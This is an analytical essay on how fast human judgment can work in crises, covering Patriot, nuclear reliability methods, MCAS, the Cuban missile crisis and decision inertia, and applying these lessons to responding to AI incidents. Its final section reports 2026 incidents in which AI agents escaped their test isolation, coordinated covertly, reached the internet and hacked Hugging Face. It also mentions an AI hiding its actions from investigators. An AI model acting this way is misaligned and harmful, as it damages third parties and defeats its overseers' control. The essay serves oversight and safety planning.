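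The general who asked for the study described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can do such a job reliably. He says that people are very poor at supervisory control, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system. The Army began teaching crews to question the machine's classifications but did not lengthen training much. Similar errors still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

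Eleven engagements are too few to estimate how often Patriot would make such mistakes, or to show that closer human control would have been better overall. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so according to Hawley, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. This did no harm only because no more missiles came.

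Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation in some situations. In an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, operators who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed, and trusting the system too little could be as dangerous as trusting it too much. People can then exercise judgment mainly before the attack, by deciding when the crew may switch to automatic mode and learning exactly what the system will do in that mode.

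## How safety engineers estimate the time people need

Whether a Patriot crew could approve every shot depended on how many missiles arrived and how long each decision took. Nuclear and aviation engineers have to answer such questions before an emergency. They compare the time available with the time people need to detect a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act.

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US nuclear regulator, describes an accident in which valves fail and water from a reactor's high-pressure circuit enters a low-pressure cooling system. If that system bursts, the core will be damaged unless the operators notice the break, work out what it is and isolate it. A radiation alarm in an auxiliary building alerts them, and they then have to pick the right emergency procedure and close two valves.

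Suppose operators must shut the valves within 40 minutes of the break. If the alarm sounds after five minutes and closing the valves takes another five, they have 30 minutes to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. If the alarm sounds after 25 minutes, they have ten.

### Why an average is not enough

A design isn't safe just because the average crew is fast enough. Most crews respond within a fairly narrow range of times, but a few take far longer. Engineers often describe this pattern with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The chance that a crew is too late is then:

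chance of being late = 1 − Φ(ln(time available / median time) / σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and σ measures how much crews differ. Suppose the median crew at each of two plants makes the diagnosis in five minutes, but σ is 0.4 at the first plant and 0.8 at the second. About one crew in six then takes more than 7.5 minutes at the first plant and more than 11 minutes at the second. With ten minutes available, 4 per cent of crews at the first plant would be late and 19 per cent at the second. With 20 minutes, the share falls to about three in 10,000 at the first plant but only to 4 per cent at the second.

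Some crews never diagnose the problem. The pilots of Air France 447 had more than four minutes and did not recognise the stall. An average calculated only from crews who succeeded therefore underestimates the time people need.

People can also have enough time and still get the answer wrong. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a method that estimates the risk of running out of time and the risk of making a mistake separately, then combines them. More time would reduce only the first risk. If 4 per cent of crews would run out of time and 10 per cent of the rest would make a mistake, the total risk of failure is 13.6 per cent.

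### The diagnosis curve

The best-known estimates come from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1983. Its time-reliability curve plots the chance that a control-room team has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event against the time since the first alarm.

| Time since the alarm | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
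|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

Between the first minute and the thirtieth, each extra ten minutes or so cuts the estimated risk of failure by a factor of ten. In the accident with the leaking valves, an alarm that came 20 minutes late would leave the operators ten minutes instead of 30, making failure 100 times as likely. After half an hour, extra time helps much less.

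Swain and Guttmann gave these numbers wide uncertainty ranges. At 30 minutes, the true value could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than their estimate. They also expected a second problem soon after the first to take longer to diagnose, so they shifted its curve ten minutes later. With that shift, a team has a one in 100 chance of still not having diagnosed the second problem after half an hour.

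The curve describes trained operators in a control room they know, with alarms and written procedures. Engineers facing a new kind of AI incident would have much less information and guidance, so the table is probably too optimistic for them.

### Designing for no help at first

Some reactor designs avoid the problem by not relying on operators at the start of an accident. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for a fixed period, commonly 10 minutes in older designs and 30 minutes under the German rule. Operators may act sooner, but the safety analysis has to show that the reactor would stay safe if they didn't.

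The choice of period makes a large difference. On the handbook's curve, one team in ten would still not know what was wrong after ten minutes, compared with one in 1,000 after 30. With a rule of this kind, engineers also don't need to predict exactly how fast a particular crew will be.

The rule protects against inaction by operators, but not against wrong actions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, a water-level reading misled the operators into cutting back the flow, and part of the core melted.

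The rule also requires an automatic response that is safe for the whole period. A reactor can shut itself down and keep cooling. An AI company could have its systems restrict themselves automatically when certain alarms sound. But if a hospital depended on one of those systems, half an hour without it might also be dangerous.

### A worked estimate

Two crews that each have 30 minutes may face very different problems. SPAR-H, a method documented in the US regulator's report NUREG/CR-6883, is meant to account for such differences. It starts with a standard chance of failure and multiplies it by a number for each of eight conditions, such as stress, training and the time available. Boring and Blackman write that industry and regulators use SPAR-H widely.

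Diagnosis starts at 0.01, or one failure in 100, and carrying out a known procedure starts at 0.001, according to the online summary *SPAR-H*. The worksheet that Kelly and Boring reproduce gives a multiplier of 5 for extreme stress and another 5 for a highly complex problem. For a crew that faces both but has the normal amount of time:

0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25

If the time is also barely adequate, meaning about two thirds of the normal amount, the multiplier is 10. The product would be 2.5, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, the method therefore applies a correction, in which M is the product of all the multipliers:

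chance of failure = 0.01 × M / (0.01 × (M − 1) + 1)

With M at 250, this is 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. The table shows how the estimate for the same stressed crew and complex problem changes with the time available.

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| About two thirds of normal | 10 | 0.72 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.25 |
| Up to twice normal, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.025 |
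| More than twice normal, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

By these figures, extra time can more than make up for stress and complexity. But it is not obvious what the normal time is. The analyst has to take it as a time in which nearly every crew would finish, because the method starts with a failure rate of 1 per cent. If it were the time an average crew takes, about half of all crews would be late. Two analysts could easily disagree about how long nearly every crew would need.

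Other conditions on the worksheet matter as much as time. Having no procedure multiplies the risk by 50, and having little experience multiplies it by 10. A team with neither a procedure nor experience would have an estimated 96 per cent chance of failing to diagnose a highly complex AI incident in the normal time, and still a 20 per cent chance with more than twice that time. These figures are not a forecast, because the method was made for reactor operators. But they suggest writing and practising procedures beforehand, instead of relying on gaining time once an incident has started.

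### Where the numbers come from

Many of these values are expert judgments. Swain and Guttmann had few measurements of how long operators took to diagnose real accidents, so the curve depends heavily on what specialists thought was reasonable. Boring and Blackman traced many of SPAR-H's multipliers back to the same handbook and found that experts had filled the gaps. Agreement between SPAR-H and the handbook is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

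The NRC acknowledges that many conventional methods were not based on strong data, and that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of its decisions. One of the NRC's newer methods, developed for accidents that begin inside a plant running at power, models the uncertainty in the times, but its error probabilities also came from a panel of experts.

Gore, Dukelow and colleagues partly checked the handbook's method by comparing a shortened version of it with operators' results in simulator exams. The operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1 per cent, and the method's average estimate differed from this by a factor of about two. That is a good result for such a rough method, but it concerns the steps operators take after the diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether the diagnosis curve is right.

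A larger international comparison between 2006 and 2010 used the simulator at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews would perform, without knowing the results. In one simulated accident, a tube broke in a steam generator. Only one of 14 crews missed the time limit when the usual signs were visible, but seven missed it when another fault hid some of those signs. The analysts' estimates for a single task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a later study at a US plant, teams sometimes reached substantially different estimates even when they used the same method.

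These comparisons support using the methods to identify risky tasks and what makes them risky. They give much less support to any exact probability, particularly a very small one. When 24 groups of operators went through ten exercises in another reactor simulator, they generally responded within the times that a draft US design standard allowed. But even if all 24 groups succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Confirming the handbook's figure of one in 1,000 at 30 minutes would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. No plant has that many crews, so engineers have to use an assumed curve to estimate the slowest responses, which matter most for safety.

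### Boeing's assumption about pilots

A simulator test can also mislead if it leaves out what makes the real emergency confusing. The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

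The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted push from MCAS, counter it immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, allowed manufacturers to assume this. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", so the system had to meet less strict safety requirements.

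Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would. The pilots saw a wheel turning beside them, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one problem to recognise, those crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered most.

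This failure had also occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, so three crews faced it in all, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

- The first crew countered several pushes before the captain switched off the electric trim, which stopped them. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good. The crew landed safely.
- On the next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 pushes over six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.
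- The Ethiopian crew switched the trim off fairly soon, but by then the nose was already so heavy that they had to keep pulling. About half a minute before the crash the trim seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed once more.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could cause, and that the FAA develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit systems to show more clearly which action to take first.

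A US House committee reported in 2020 that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. One slow pilot among several quick ones hardly changes an average, but a passenger aircraft has to be safe with slower crews too. A company that times its engineers on a single, clearly labelled AI alert could get a similarly misleading figure.

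### Thirty-five seconds over New York

After US Airways flight 1549 landed in the Hudson, the NTSB tested whether the captain could have reached a runway. Pilots in an Airbus simulator started from a point just before the engines lost thrust and tried to glide to LaGuardia or Teterboro. They landed successfully in eight of 15 usable runs.

In all eight successes, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. The pilots knew exactly what would happen and what they were supposed to do, so they spent no time recognising the bird strike or choosing where to go. The investigators made one run with a 35-second delay to account for that time, and the pilot did not reach the runway.

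A single run proves little, especially since several immediate turns failed too. But the delay matters because flight 1549 was losing height and flying away from LaGuardia. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines descends at about 1,600 feet per minute at its best gliding speed, so it would lose about 930 feet in 35 seconds. The plane had only about 3,000 feet to begin with. The 35 seconds was not a generous allowance either, since nearly a minute passed after the bird strike before the real captain told the controller that he couldn't make LaGuardia.

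The captain later said that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if the aircraft fell short there would be nowhere else to land. The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river gave the best chance of survival, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. His decision would have looked like a mistake if judged only by the eight successful runs.

The crew's checklist also needed more time than they had. Airbus had written it for a loss of both engines above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered a version for low altitude. The pilots were supposed to wait 30 seconds for the engines to relight, switch them off, and wait another 30 seconds before trying again. Those waits alone would have taken a minute of an emergency that lasted about three and a half minutes. The flight recorder shows that the thrust levers did not reach idle, the second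 step, until about 50 seconds after the bird strike. The crew never got past the first of the checklist's three parts, and the instructions for ditching were in the third.

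## Which decisions need longer deliberation

The captain of flight 1549 had to choose where to land within about a minute. President Kennedy and his advisers took six days to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy thought afterwards that they had chosen more prudently than they would have in the first 24 hours. Their decision had five features that make recognition insufficient: the event was new, their goals conflicted, some possible effects were permanent, an opponent would react, and the decision-makers disagreed about values.

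### The first day and the sixth

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba. He met his main advisers before noon and secretly recorded the meeting. In the transcript (JFK Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*), Secretary of State Dean Rusk begins by outlining two broad courses of action. The United States could bomb the sites without warning, or warn the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, consult its allies and isolate Cuba.

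Most of those who gave an opinion leaned towards bombing. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought a quick strike would give the Soviets a better chance to back off than a long public build-up. Vice President Lyndon Johnson said he would take the missiles out if the commanders agreed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire and also hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores. Kennedy was not ready to decide on a wider strike or an invasion, but he said they were "certainly going to do number one", which meant destroying the missiles.

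General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a naval blockade that morning, but only to keep out new missiles after bombers had destroyed the existing ones. On 22 October Kennedy announced a blockade without an air strike.

| | Air strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles already in Cuba | Would destroy most, but never all | Would leave them in place, with about 50 ready by mid-December |
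| Warning to the Soviet Union | Little or none | Public |
| Immediate deaths | Two or three thousand Cubans, if the strike included airfields | None, unless a ship resisted |
| Next step if it failed | More strikes, and perhaps an invasion | A strike or an invasion, possibly against missiles that were ready to fire |

The figure of 50 missiles comes from JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), where Kennedy mentions it as a drawback of the blockade.

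### What people can do with more time

Rusk said that none of them had really believed the Soviets would go so far. People may mistake a new kind of event for a familiar one, as the CIA had done a month earlier. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the journalist Michael Dobbs (2008), describes how an informant in a Cuban port saw rockets more than 20 metres long coming off a Soviet ship. The informant was right, but CIA analysts decided that he had probably seen anti-aircraft missiles, which are half as long. An official estimate had just concluded that nuclear missiles in Cuba would not fit Soviet policy. With more time, people can look for evidence that distinguishes between explanations. They can also find someone who knows about similar events, as the chiefs at the burning pumping station eventually did.

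Kennedy's advisers wanted to remove the missiles, keep their allies and avoid a wider war, and every option served some of these goals but undermined others. Consulting the allies would have kept their trust, but Kennedy pointed out that warning them meant "warning everybody". National security adviser McGeorge Bundy saw a political advantage in bombing only the missile sites, but McNamara feared that Cuba's remaining aircraft would then attack the American coast.

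When goals conflict, time allows people to work out what each option would involve. Military planners worked through the first night on five versions of the strike. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17* gives their estimates: 52 flights for the missile sites and nuclear stores alone, 194 if the strike included other air forces and air defences, and 2,002 for all significant military targets, including tanks. Time also allows people to return to an idea mentioned only in passing, such as the blockade.

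The more permanent a decision's effects, the more delay a team should accept in order to check it. A fire commander can often correct a mistake within a minute or so, but nobody can undo an air strike. Suppose an irreversible action has a 30 per cent chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would cause 100 units of harm. If a day of investigation would cut that chance to 20 per cent, it would prevent 10 units of harm on average, so it is worth doing as long as the delay itself causes less than 10. If people could undo most of the damage, so that a mistake caused only 10 units, the same investigation would prevent just one unit on average.

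An opponent may also change plans in response to what the decision-makers do. Kennedy saw that if he announced a strike four days ahead, the Soviets could announce within three days that the missiles had warheads and would fire if attacked. His brother Robert, the attorney general, thought that after a strike they might send new missiles and threaten to attack Turkey or Iran in return. With more time, people can think through several rounds of moves and replies. But the opponent gets the extra time too, and Soviet crews used it to prepare their missiles. An AI system that hid its actions once it detected an investigation would also gain from delay.

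More facts would not have settled how many Cuban deaths President Kennedy's advisers should accept to make American cities safer, or whether a surprise attack was wrong in itself. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled passing his brother a note during the early talk of an air strike, in which he wrote that he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese leader, had felt when he was planning Pearl Harbor. People cannot learn from experience to answer such questions quickly, because no outcome shows which answer was right. With more time, they can state their disagreement openly, hear from those who would suffer the consequences, and refer the choice to someone with the authority to make it. The president's group did only some of this, as it met in secret and congressional leaders saw the evidence only on the day of the announcement.

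### Would a faster decision have meant an air strike?

People often claim that Kennedy would have bombed Cuba if he had had less time. In one what-if history, described by its author on the History News Network, a shorter timeline leads to bombing. Kennedy came close to saying the same in The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded two months after the crisis. He said that about 15 advisers had frequently changed their views over five or six days, and that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. Together with his words on the first morning, this is good evidence that a strike was more likely on 16 October than later.

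The evidence does not show that a strike was certain. Just after Kennedy said they would take out the missiles, Bundy asked whether he had definitely decided against a political solution, and someone, probably Taylor, answered that they would develop both. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*, lists a naval blockade among the questions Kennedy wanted to settle, although he was sure that the known missiles had to go. *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, reports that Adlai Stevenson, the UN ambassador, urged Kennedy that same day to try a peaceful solution first.

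A quick decision to bomb would also have left some time to reconsider. McNamara said the air force could attack within hours if it absolutely had to, but that the chiefs would prefer to wait for days. The effect of a shorter deadline would have depended on its cause. If the deadline had been short because the missiles were almost ready to fire, McNamara might have turned against a strike. He told the meeting that he would strongly urge against an air attack if he saw a warhead beside a launcher able to fire it.

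Extra time did not change everyone's mind. The Joint Chiefs still favoured an air strike after four days of discussion. On 27 October they recommended attacking within 36 hours, with 1,080 flights on the first day, according to Time. Dobbs argues that the outcome depended heavily on Kennedy's character. If he is right, the six days may have mattered mainly because they gave a cautious president time to find an alternative and win support for it. A president who shared the chiefs' views might have used that time to prepare a better strike.

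Historians also distrust the early accounts of how well the group deliberated. The president and his aides gave the press flattering stories. One admirer later described Robert Kennedy as a dove from the start, but the recordings show he was one of the leading advocates of invasion on the first day. Dobbs calls the meeting on 27 October "government by exhaustion", in which tired men stumbled towards a compromise.

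Nobody knows what would have followed a strike. Dobbs thinks Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation or retaliated in Berlin, and that Soviet officers in Cuba might have used nuclear weapons to defend themselves. Kennedy's advisers did not discover that last danger in six days of deliberation. On 20 October, McNamara told Kennedy there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians on the island. There were actually 43,000 Soviet troops, with 98 short-range nuclear warheads that Kennedy did not know about. The advisers still reduced this risk by choosing the less drastic option.

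### How leaders and groups think in a crisis

Political psychologists have tried to measure whether leaders think less flexibly as a crisis gets worse. They usually measure integrative complexity, which describes how a person reasons, regardless of what the person wants. *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, from the University of British Columbia, divides it into differentiation, or seeing several dimensions of an issue, and integration, or connecting them. A leader who says only that the missiles are a threat would score low. One who also says that bombing them might provoke an attack on Berlin, and weighs the two dangers against each other, would score higher.

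Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from two crises that ended in war (1914 and 1950) and three that did not (1911, 1948 and 1962). Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

Five crises can't show that simple thinking causes wars. Leaders who have already decided to fight may stop discussing alternatives or simplify what they say to outsiders. In *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995) found that American leaders' private remarks were significantly more complex than their public ones. They found no significant difference between hawks and doves, so complex reasoning does not necessarily lead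 to restraint.

Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, studied leaders of three great powers and found that less complex statements went with more extreme responses. But this link was no longer significant once he controlled for how serious the threat was and whether violence had started the crisis. A violent start may produce both simple statements and extreme responses. A team therefore can't use this measure to judge whether its decision is good, but it still has reason to ask what it has left out if its discussion has narrowed to a single consideration.

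In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the theory of threat rigidity. They argued that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information, fall back on familiar responses and concentrate control at the top. This can help if the threat is familiar and the usual response works, but it is dangerous if the threat is new. They based the theory on earlier research at each of these levels and did not test it as a whole. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits the theory only in part. Control narrowed to a few men, but they seriously considered more options as the week went on.

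The psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about testing their plan. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when Kennedy approved a landing by Cuban exiles that failed within days. Kennedy said in his interview that his officials' advice had been unanimous and wrong. By contrast, Janis thought many of the same people deliberated well during the missile crisis. However, he chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and he relied on participants' accounts because the recordings were not yet public.

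Experiments have given the theory weak support. In 1977 Matie Flowers tested groups that differed in how close-knit they were and how their leaders behaved. Groups proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts when leaders encouraged discussion and withheld their own opinions, but close-knit groups did no worse than others. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full theory. The evidence for having the leader speak last is stronger than the evidence for worrying about a team whose members get on well.

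### When people deliberate for too long

Emergency commanders who have only bad options sometimes keep thinking until it is too late to use any of them. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, call this decision inertia. In their account, people repeatedly assess the situation, think of options and evaluate them, although no useful information is arriving. They stay focused on the decision and know that delay is dangerous, but they are also afraid of what will happen if they act.

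Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, with an average of 24 years' service, for *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*. Each described a difficult decision with serious consequences that would have been very hard to reverse. The commanders wanted to save lives and to avoid causing harm, for example to their own crews. They imagined what could go wrong if they acted, and then what could go wrong if they didn't. Some also thought about legal action, criticism from colleagues or their organisation's reputation. One police commander said such worries, which were "not really about public safety", sometimes delayed decisions.

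The interviews describe how inertia feels to experienced commanders but don't measure how common it is, because the researchers asked for difficult cases and deliberately did not count how many commanders mentioned each problem. The commanders also said that their experience and sense of responsibility gave them the confidence to act, but the researchers did not test this claim.

*How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies* (Fradera, 2015) summarises an earlier study by Alison, Power and colleagues, who observed a two-day exercise simulating a plane crash over a city. Nearly 200 professionals from 14 agencies took part, with each agency in its own room. The researchers focused on six critical issues that a panel of experts had chosen. When an issue needed more than two agencies, participants were more likely to act successfully if they felt time pressure. Without it, they kept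 collecting information within their own agency instead of coordinating with the others.

One issue, handing control to the local authority, had no clear deadline, but the strategy group had made it an explicit goal and the agencies communicated well about it. A clear goal may therefore help as much as a deadline. This was only one exercise with six issues, though, and the researchers did not assign the deadlines at random, so the urgent issues may also have been simpler.

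Authority may make hesitation worse. In *Avoidant authority* (2023), 234 US soldiers worked through eight scenarios in which every choice could cause harm, playing either a battalion commander or a lower-ranking company commander. Soldiers found decisions harder and avoided action more often when they felt more powerful, particularly in military scenarios. But their assigned rank had no significant effect on whether they avoided action, so something else about a scenario may have made them feel both powerful and reluctant to act.

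Telling people in advance that some loss is unavoidable may help them act. May, Palace and colleagues (2025), in *Virtue, choice, and storytelling*, showed 119 people a simulated suicide attack with four hostages and an injured woman. Some read that it isn't always possible to save everyone, and that saving a few was acceptable. They showed less inertia than those told only to save as many people as possible. Only six participants had any experience of emergency decisions, so it isn't clear that the message would help professionals. The message could also make a team give up on people it could have saved.

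The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) cites the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, as a case where a decision came too late. The public inquiry found that commanders could and should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50 a.m., but the fire service didn't drop its advice to stay in the flats until 2:47. The inquiry said this advice had become an article of faith in the fire service, so commanders may hardly have considered changing it, rather than deliberated for too long. A deadline helps people who keep weighing the same options, but those who have never questioned the plan need to agree beforehand on a sign that it should be abandoned.

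### Gaining time and using it

Kennedy gained his six days largely through secrecy. McNamara expected the news to get out within about a week, and Kennedy kept to his public schedule, including a campaign trip to Connecticut on the second day. Secrecy also kept him from consulting most of his allies or Congress.

The blockade then served as a holding action. Kennedy said it was a minimum step, and that he could have moved gradually to something more forceful if it had failed. It also put more pressure on the Soviets than he had expected, because they did not want Americans to board ships carrying secret equipment. But it did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Each day, more of them came closer to readiness, and McNamara would have opposed a strike once they were ready. A holding action can preserve one option while another expires, so a team should note which options will expire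 and when.

A holding action also needs supervision. On 24 October Kennedy believed that his navy was about to intercept Soviet ships carrying missiles, but the ships were more than 500 miles apart. Dobbs adds that overloaded communications delayed emergency messages by four hours. No experiment has compared crises with and without holding actions, so the evidence for them consists of cases like this one. One holding action in an AI crisis would be to cut off a suspect agent's network access while keeping its memory and logs. Deleting the agent would not qualify, because investigators could not recover the evidence.

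People can also do some of the deliberation before a crisis. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of plans in the form "if X happens, I will do Y" and found that such plans improved goal achievement by about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Most of the goals were much simpler than managing an emergency. Preparing a plan also takes work that may turn out to be unnecessary, and people may follow the plan where it doesn't fit, as the commanders at Grenfell did.

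A team can ask one member to argue against its plan. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups of business students who had such a dissenter with groups who sought consensus. Judges rated the dissenter groups' recommendations more highly, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to go on working together. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to disagree. A leader who knows that a colleague has doubts should therefore hear from that colleague before assigning anyone else to argue against the plan.

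In a premortem, which Gary Klein developed, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each spend two minutes writing down why. Everyone has to criticise the plan, so nobody looks disloyal. In a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened, which supports the idea behind the premortem. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than a list of pros and cons or an ordinary critique did.

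Neither experiment tested whether the revised plans worked better. Lower confidence is useful to a team that is too sure of itself, but it could keep a hesitant team deliberating. The two minutes cover only the writing, and the team needs more time to compare the lists and change the plan. A premortem makes sense only after the team has chosen a provisional action and set a time to act unless someone finds a serious flaw.

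## Which human judgments AI crises require in seconds, minutes and hours

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI had much more time than President Kennedy's advisers, but for most of it they did not realise they had anything to decide. OpenAI was training AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and testing how well they could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

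### How long people took to notice, understand and stop

An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and agents first reached the internet on 26 May, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. But OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

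On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server that held the messages. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally clearing the message board, and resumed testing. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again.

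*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next few days for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of the company's computers in under 13 hours. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. At that point OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved.

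Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data had leaked. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and at 17:37 they began stopping the tests.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent assigned to search for information reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Both reports could be right if staff stepped in quickly but failed to stop the run.

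| Event | Began | People noticed | People understood | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages and get online | 12 and 26 May | Late May | After 19 July | Interrupted on 5–6 July, back by 8 July |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, at Hugging Face | 20 July | Wound down on 12–13 July |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's research systems | By 13 July | 12:03 on 19 July | By 17:37 on 19 July | From 17:37 on 19 July |
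| Agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | Within about 18 minutes | By 25 September | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

OpenAI noticed the September escape much faster than the earlier ones, but stopping it still took hours. In May and June, people saw the signs but did not recognise how serious they were, or did not tell those who needed to know. The outcome did not depend on how fast one person could react in any of these events.

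OpenAI also took time to see that two of the events were connected. When the alert came on 19 July, nothing suggested a link to Hugging Face, where the attack had died down six days earlier. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches were much better evidence than timing, because unrelated faults often happen in the same week.

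Such evidence may not be available at first. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented, so nobody outside the company could tell whether this was part of the same escape, a separate one, or a false lead. A team in that position can investigate both events together without announcing that they are connected.

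### Six tasks and the time each one needs

Responders can make a quick judgment reliably if there are valid cues and they have practised with clear feedback. It also matters how much time they have, whether they can undo a mistake, and how far they have to rely on machines. The table applies these tests to six tasks. Its ratings are inferences from firefighting, nursing, aviation and other fields, and from the 2026 incidents, not measurements of people responding to AI systems.

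| Task | Valid cues | Practice with feedback | Time window | Can people undo it? | Reliance on machines | Reasonable pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an anomaly | Good for known faults, uncertain for new ones | Frequent, but mostly on harmless events | Minutes | Yes | Very high | Seconds to minutes |
| Halting one job | Good, if people know which job it is | Easy to arrange | Seconds to minutes | Mostly | High | Seconds, under a rule agreed beforehand |
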